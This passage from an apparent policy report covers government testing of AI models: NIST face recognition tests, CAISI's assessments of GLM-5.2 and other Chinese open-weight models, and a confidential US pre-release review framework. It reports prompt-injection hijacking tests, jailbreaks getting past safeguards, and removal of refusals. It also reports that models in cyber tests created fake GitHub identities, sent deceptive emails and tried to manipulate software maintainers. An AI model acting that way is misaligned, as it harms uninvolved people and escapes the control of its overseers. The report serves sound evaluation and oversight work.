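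Amazon's objection was partly valid, because NIST's ban on contacting servers excludes a cloud service in the form that customers buy. But NIST accepts prototypes, and Microsoft, which also sold face recognition through its cloud, submitted several. Amazon could probably have done the same, although the score would have applied only to its algorithm and not to the whole service.

Testing Amazon's live service would have exposed NIST's confidential police and visa photographs to the company, the usual drawback of testing through a remote endpoint. Castro asked Congress to have NIST extend its tests to cloud systems and to infrared systems, such as the one Apple uses to unlock phones.

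In June 2020, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. Civil rights groups and some of its investors had been urging it to stop selling the service to police, according to Fortune (2020). NIST had no Rekognition score to inform that debate.

### How buyers gave the test commercial force

A good NIST score helps a company sell its software. The FRVT agreement lets developers use their results if they add a statement that NIST does not endorse the product. The GenAI challenges are stricter and forbid participants to advertise their ranking. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) shows how a company can use a ranking for publicity.

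Buyers also came to expect the scores. Biometric Update describes NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts and an explicit requirement for some. An executive at the vendor Tech5 told Biometric Update that customers consult NIST's fingerprint tests when they choose large identity systems. The publication and the vendor both have reasons to stress the tests' value, but the high turnout fits their account.

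Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, told the House that companies competed for the best NIST scores. At the same hearing, Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the government could require NIST evaluation, or a similar independent ranking, for the systems it buys. Such a rule would leave submission voluntary in law but make it a condition of selling to the government.

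Commercial pressure also pushes developers to improve whatever the test rewards. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a prime incentive for developers was to reduce false negatives overall, and planned to report results in a way that would also push developers to make false-positive rates similar across groups. Parker said a month later that companies were now looking at this. His testimony is weak evidence that they succeeded, but it suggests that an evaluator without legal powers can influence developers through the figures it publishes.

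Commercial pressure leads vendors to submit to testing only where buyers ask for a score. Police bought Amazon's Rekognition without one, so Amazon could stay out of the test.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Like the face recognition tests, AITE uses sequestered data and reports named results. If it also adopted their limit on repeat submissions, a company that released a new model every two months could enter only half of its models. NIST could also easily copy the face tests' practice of reporting false positives and false negatives separately.

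Submitting a small software package is much harder with the largest general-purpose models, which, unlike face recognition algorithms, cannot run on one processor core without an internet connection. Amazon's difficulty was unusual among face recognition companies, but it would be normal for companies with closed general-purpose models.

Validation would also have to change. NIST can require a face recognition algorithm to produce identical outputs on two machines. If a general-purpose model's answers vary, an evaluator would instead have to compare patterns across many answers.

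Face recognition also makes rare errors unusually cheap to measure. From n photographs of different people, an evaluator can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that should not match. With 10,000 photographs, that gives:

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

At NIST's time limits, one processor core could make all the templates and compare all the pairs in under six hours. Each photograph appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent, but there are enough of them to study false-match rates near one in a million. AITE's public-safety test has only 3,000 trials, and each new trial needs another set of images, a human label and a separate answer from the model.

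The labels are also simpler, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and official records usually settle which. Many uses of general-purpose models, such as giving advice or summarising a report, have no single correct answer to check against. Some face recognition labels are still wrong. In the 12-million-person search, NIST reported a miss rate of 0.45% for Microsoft's entry, or 0.27% after a correction that appears to allow for mislabelled photographs. Labelling mistakes matter more as software improves, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

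A police force that buys face recognition software wants it to do roughly what NIST tests, while buyers of general-purpose models want them for many different tasks. AITE is therefore most likely to gain the same commercial influence in fields where many buyers need a model for the same task, such as checking variant calls in genetics laboratories.

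## Can a government compare models that were never submitted?

A government can compare models that were never submitted if it can get access to them. It can download open-weight models and, with an account, send test questions to closed models sold through a public API. CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025 and published their scores beside those of American models.

A developer that had no part in a test can object that the tester used its product incorrectly, as Amazon did after the ACLU tested Rekognition, and sometimes the developer is right.

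### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind the American models. In cyber, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and so about four months behind.

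CAISI used nine tests of ability. These are the scores in percent, with standard errors:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
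| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

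ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 security puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other eight tests are public, and the maths problems come from school competitions.

GLM-5.2 trailed all three American models on every cyber and software test. Its 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 on PortBench is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap on FrontierScience could easily be due to chance. Every model scored at least 95% in maths, so those tests are of little use for ranking them.

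Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

To estimate overall ability, CAISI combined results from 15 tests and 35 models, using the ability-and-difficulty formula from AI 800-3. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has a 91% chance.

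#### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a quantised version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including maximum thinking, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. For the maths tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

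It accessed the American models through APIs. For the tests of ability, it used versions with "system-level safeguards" disabled, which are protections outside the model, such as filters that screen requests. All the models, including GLM-5.2, still had the refusal behavior from their training.

#### Safeguards and cost

CAISI tested safeguards separately, using the publicly available versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of a private set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

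In another private test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could hijack a model working as an agent. No publicly known attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI's safeguard results therefore give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

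The report has no cost comparison. CAISI's nearest figures are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, which it assessed two months earlier.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI published its first assessment of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

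In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's result on cost had improved. V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven. CAISI used the developers' listed token prices and counted only tasks that both models solved. The figures estimate a customer's bill and are little help in estimating the cost of running V4 Pro on one's own machines.

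UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

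CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. NIST lists no later assessment of a named model.

### Two months behind, or eight?

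DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests.

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests, and all four were public. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others: PortBench, CTF-Archive and a partly private version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Contamination may have raised V4 Pro's scores on some public tests. But CTF-Archive is public too, so V4 Pro may also just be worse at the kind of work these three tests require.

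CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not select them by their results. This protects well against bias, though outsiders could check it only if CAISI published the list beforehand. The commitment didn't cover every chart. One chart compares DeepSeek's chosen tests, on which V4 Pro looks level with American models, with tests from CAISI's suite on which the model lags.

The weight given to each field also affects the comparison. CAISI weighted five fields equally in the DeepSeek assessment, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only listed test of abstract reasoning. The table for GLM-5.2 has no test of abstract reasoning. The lag fell from eight months to about six between the two reports, but it would be unsafe to conclude that Chinese developers had caught up by two months.

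### How alike were the conditions?

CAISI kept many conditions the same. On most tests where models worked as agents, it used the same simple harness and a fixed budget of "weighted tokens", in which each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and the total it reads, including repeats, counts another 2%. For example, suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, and repeats bring its total reading to 10 million:

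200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000

This agent would just fit the 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified. The formula stops a model from gaining an advantage by giving very long answers, but it doesn't account for price differences between models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and the American models through APIs. This difference is probably a minor problem for the comparison, because CAISI checked its setup against Z.ai's scores and each American company had a strong incentive to run its model well. But while CAISI can retest the same GLM-5.2 file next year, it may not be able to retest the same versions of the American models.

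The filters are a bigger difference. CAISI was right to want them off when testing ability, but an ordinary customer cannot switch off a company's filters. CAISI has agreements with American developers, and its comparison with a model that nobody submitted probably depended on those developers' cooperation.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI compared American models protected by their companies' filters to GLM-5.2 running on its own. This is realistic for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's customers might encounter extra filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that results there may differ, especially on security and safeguards.

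#### Who chose the American models?

CAISI chose all the reference models, and the choice affects how far behind a Chinese model appears. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 17 points behind Opus 4.8 but 36 behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only a limited release. The first gap would matter more to a company deciding which model to buy, and the second to an official who wants to know how far ahead American developers are.

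In the DeepSeek cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is reasonable, but one model is a weak basis for a claim about American prices.

The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to check. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%, but notes that they were unnamed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a customer could have bought them.

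### Could an outsider repeat the work?

An outsider with enough computing power could repeat much of the work on GLM-5.2, because its weights and most of the tests are public. PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions are private, so outsiders cannot check those results. Most outsiders also could not get unfiltered versions of the American models.

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8, as described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. These are the results from different testers, converted to percentages where necessary:

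| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | 38.1% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | – | – |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 32.6% | 3.8% |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0% | – | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | – | – | about 54% |
| CAISI, September | – | – | about 61% |

CAISI and the Japanese institute got fairly close results for GLM-5.2, and both put it well behind Opus 4.8. But the Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was badly wrong. The model scored 0.61 out of 16, lower than its predecessor, although others had reported that it was much better at cyberattacks.

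The institute found in its records that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three harness settings for the model's reasoning, including whether the harness sent earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, but the institute could not say which change had helped most. It compared the new scores with Opus 4.8's earlier one.

Z.ai might have spotted the fault quickly if it had taken part. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 because it followed the recommended settings, which included preserving the model's reasoning. The Japanese institute noticed its mistake because the score was absurdly low. A fault that lowered the score by only a tenth could easily have gone unnoticed.

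The three later scores for GLM-5.3 aren't fully comparable either. The Japanese institute gave the model one try at each task, while CAISI took the best of three. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says the company ran the model in Claude Code and combined everything the model achieved across three "revisions" of each task. Both CAISI's method and Z.ai's tend to produce higher scores than a single try.

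### Does the choice of models follow national policy?

Every named model that has been the subject of a public CAISI assessment since 2025 is Chinese. NIST says the centre's duties include representing American interests abroad and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates".

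The trade publication MeriTalk reported that NIST was looking for companies to host open-weight models so that CAISI could carry out evaluations the Trump administration had assigned it in the AI Action Plan. National policy therefore seems to influence which models CAISI assesses.

However, a political choice of subject does not make the scores wrong. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The Japanese results also support CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

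CAISI also has a practical reason for the choice, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and it can test them without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its own cyber tests because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. But CAISI could also buy access to an American model and publish a full report on the version customers use. CAISI's tables include American models' scores, but only for comparison, so readers learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

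### What the developer still controls

The developer of an open-weight model decides when outsiders can run it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment came out almost three weeks after the weights were due, and anyone could have copied them by then.

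Evaluators may be able to run only some of their tests on a model before its weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July and said that the "hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models.

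An evaluator can remove the learned refusals from an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, without the developer's help. CAISI chose not to do this with GLM-5.2, so the model's scores could understate what it can do once someone removes them. The effect is probably small on ExploitBench, because GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten tasks that CAISI checked.

An evaluator working without the developer's help also has no access to the developer's internal records. CAISI cannot check whether Z.ai's training data contains public test questions, or read the results of tests that Z.ai ran but did not publish. Private tests such as PortBench partly solve the problem of test questions appearing in training data, but the downloaded file does not reveal unpublished results.

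In return, the developer can't refuse the test or choose a special version for it. Z.ai could not give CAISI a better GLM-5.2 than the one everyone else downloaded. Z.ai's competitors can run tests too. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, as a competitor, has an interest in that result, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test its safeguards.

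## How are unreleased frontier models tested, and are all developers treated alike?

Developers give CAISI and AISI access to unreleased models under private agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and the evaluators test mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. In August 2026 the White House completed a separate framework for reviewing the most capable closed models before release, but refused to publish it. The known details show that developers do not all enter on the same terms, and outsiders cannot check whether those that enter face the same test.

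### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either company could have stopped sharing its models.

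The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

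The stated purpose changed too. In a 2024 press release, NIST wrote mostly about safety and said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. In a 2026 press release, NIST wrote about national security and international competition in AI and did not mention the British institute. Because these are press releases, the working arrangements may have changed less than the wording.

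Evaluators from other US agencies may join CAISI's tests. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where an evaluator could, for example, compare a model's answer about weapons design with information the government would never send to a company's servers.

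CAISI shares information with the developer, which may then voluntarily improve its product, but the public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include all companies that build frontier models.

#### What testing with reduced safeguards can find

In August 2026, AISI reported in unusual detail that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software projects.

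AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. Customers could already use Mythos 5 by then, so this was not purely a pre-release test, but evaluators use the same method on unreleased models. The test revealed behaviour that a fixed list of questions would probably have missed. It also showed that such tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

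The figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. AISI said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. If a single decision by a model leads to ten fake accounts, the count rises by ten.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up an assessment with the following steps:

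1. **Benchmark:** Agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. **Decision:** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, determines whether a model is covered.
3. **Early inquiry:** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered.
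4. **Access:** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Partners:** The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out a compulsory licence.

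The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a company planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. From 1 October, the banks would have a month to fix weaknesses in their own systems before the public could use the model to look for them.

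The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the order's threshold, although CAISI could examine it under its own agreements.

CAISI has a small part in the order. Its parent agency, NIST, advises on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA director must consult about which models are covered. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House; the president's science adviser; the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and officials from the Department of War.

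### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August an official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House reviewed the final version with companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described it to reporters.

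According to an account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited access for the developer's own employees and detailed logs of everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

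The limit on employees' access could be one of the framework's more useful parts. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, and Nolan notes that critics have called this a blind spot in earlier proposals. But the limit also makes participation burdensome, because a company that relies on its best model to write code would have to restrict employees' use of it for up to a month.

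#### Open models

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order itself made no such exclusion.

Once an open model is public, the government can test it without the developer's help. But a review before release arguably matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall published weights. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry the US government most, although their developers might not have volunteered them anyway.

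Companies that build open models could gain or lose from the exclusion. They avoid the cost and delay of a review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". Others did not know whether they could submit an open-weight model, or what would happen if they did.

#### Who was in the room

Smaller developers also objected to how the White House drew up the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

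Consulting first with the companies whose models are most likely to be covered is reasonable, but those companies have the most to gain from terms that suit large companies. Secure storage, access logs and a month of restricted use cost a company with one product and fifty employees far more, relative to its size, than Google. The smaller company may never reach the threshold, but it can't plan for the possibility without knowing the terms.

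Critics with very different views of regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

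### The refusal to release the documents

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on. It sued on 1 September, and the government handed over 132 pages of records in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the disclosure as "very" partial.

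Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government that month and narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four offices that it would withhold every relevant record it had found. The 30 records totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

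#### The reasons for secrecy

The government cited three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act for that document. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within and between agencies.

The first exemption is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, that material being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This implies that the framework was unclassified. A few passages may describe the classified benchmark, or the government may have classified the document later. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because the document was final and officials had gone through it with private companies.

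Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order makes only the benchmarking method classified. The order's text supports this, because it requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when the government handles a company's model but does not require secrecy about the rules.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark and the names of trusted partners secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a list of the tasks might show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. A thief who knew which organisations had early access to a model could try to steal it by breaking into one of them.

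These reasons do not apply to the length of the review, the security rules or the criteria for choosing partners. In its face recognition tests, NIST kept the photographs secret but published the software requirements, time limits and scoring rules. The White House could do much the same, so that companies that were not at the August meeting would at least know what taking part involves.

### Are the criteria the same for every developer?

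In AITE, an outsider can read the task and the formula and see that they apply to every entrant. The private routes offer much less to compare:

| | AITE | CAISI agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter? | Anyone who accepts the rules | Companies that reach an agreement | Developers of closed models that meet the threshold |
| Are the terms public? | In outline | In brief summary | No |
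| Who judges the result? | NIST, with a published formula | CAISI and other agencies | The NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Who sees the result? | Everyone | Mainly the government and the developer | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

A fair process would give evaluators comparable access to every model, put comparable effort into testing each one and apply the same threshold to all of them, though any of these could easily vary between developers. The prompts don't have to be identical, because evaluators looking for dangerous abilities want each model's best performance.

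NIST says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they do not always. If one company removes its safeguards and another leaves them on, the first company's model may look more dangerous simply because that company cooperated more fully.

The version submitted also matters, because one developer might submit its final model while another submits a version from three weeks earlier and continues to train it. Officials asked for models close to release, which should limit the problem, but the framework reportedly lets the company choose the version.

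Time may be the largest difference, because the order allows "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each day of testing has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance of finding the flaw within n days is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 14% after three days, 40% after ten and 79% after thirty. Two equally flawed models could therefore receive very different reports if one company allowed three days and the other a month. Before the framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service warned that a review might be too short to identify the risks.

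In June 2026 the government treated two developers differently. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic responded by suspending its newest models worldwide. Later that month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The models may have posed different risks, or officials may have learned from the first case. Without published criteria, neither company could show that it had been treated worse than the other.

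Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of favouring some companies and retaliating against others. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so it is not a neutral source. But even an administration that treated every company fairly would struggle to disprove this accusation while keeping its rules secret.

### Who could check?

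Each developer knows how the government tested its own model but not how it tested a competitor's. Members of Congress can question officials, and a judge may be able to examine the withheld records, but neither would learn from the seven-page framework how evaluators had applied it to a particular model. That leaves the agencies to judge whether they have treated developers alike.

#### One agency sets the standard and applies it

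The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. The group also points out that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether the government chose them properly.

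The objection is a little too strong, because the order gives several agencies joint responsibility for the benchmark and requires the NSA director to consult other officials. But these officials all work for the same president, and one of the agencies, CISA, is in poor condition. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

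The federation proposes that outside research centres assess the evaluation standards. Its candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government, have secure buildings and already know the agencies involved. The government would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

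These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would have little reason to be lenient with them. But they do depend on the Department of War, which also contains the NSA. They would probably be good at catching technical mistakes and less able to resist political pressure. The federation accepts that another assessor would take money and time, which is already short in a review of at most 30 days.

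Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be an easier reform. A hospital network that the government had turned down could then compare itself with those criteria, without anyone having to reveal details of the benchmark.

#### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, now CAISSI, could have been the independent technical check, but it has been unstable. Its director left in April 2026 after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

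In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

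The November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, described staff reporting informally to a White House office and may concern the same arrangement. Both reports rely on unnamed officials. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but said it would ensure continued American leadership in AI.

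Coordination is a problem when several agencies want to test the same model in the same month, and a single line of command could spare developers duplicate tests. The critics fear that officials might soften the centre's findings in the future, but the reported move does not prove that anyone has already done so.

But the arrangement concentrates power. Cairncross helps manage the centre that tests the models, and the NSA director must consult him about which models are covered. His office also withheld the framework documents and, in September, asked companies to keep new models from Britain's testers. A company that believed the government had tested its model unfairly would probably have to complain to the people responsible for the test.

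### Britain's access and the "US first" request

A second government can provide a check that agencies in one administration cannot. If AISI and CAISI test the same model separately and get different results, they can compare methods and look for the mistake, as three institutes did with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Anthropic gave the UK's AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with the US institute under an agreement between the two institutes, as MeriTalk reported. The US institute did not yet have its own agreement with Anthropic, a US company.

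In September 2026 the order of testing became a diplomatic problem. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

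A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: American systems should be secure before partners received the models, and the companies were American. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force, because if a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, each additional organisation with early access increases the chance of a leak before the agencies have fixed those flaws. The request also resembles the sequence in Executive Order 14409, in which the government sees a model before its trusted partners do. But the White House had not said whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, so AISI could not know whether it would get access later or not at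 all.

AISI could still have bought ordinary access to models already on sale. But it would have lost the chance to report problems before release, and it would not have had the versions with reduced safeguards unless the companies agreed to supply them later. A British test on the ordinary version would then have been hard to compare with an American test on the version with reduced safeguards.

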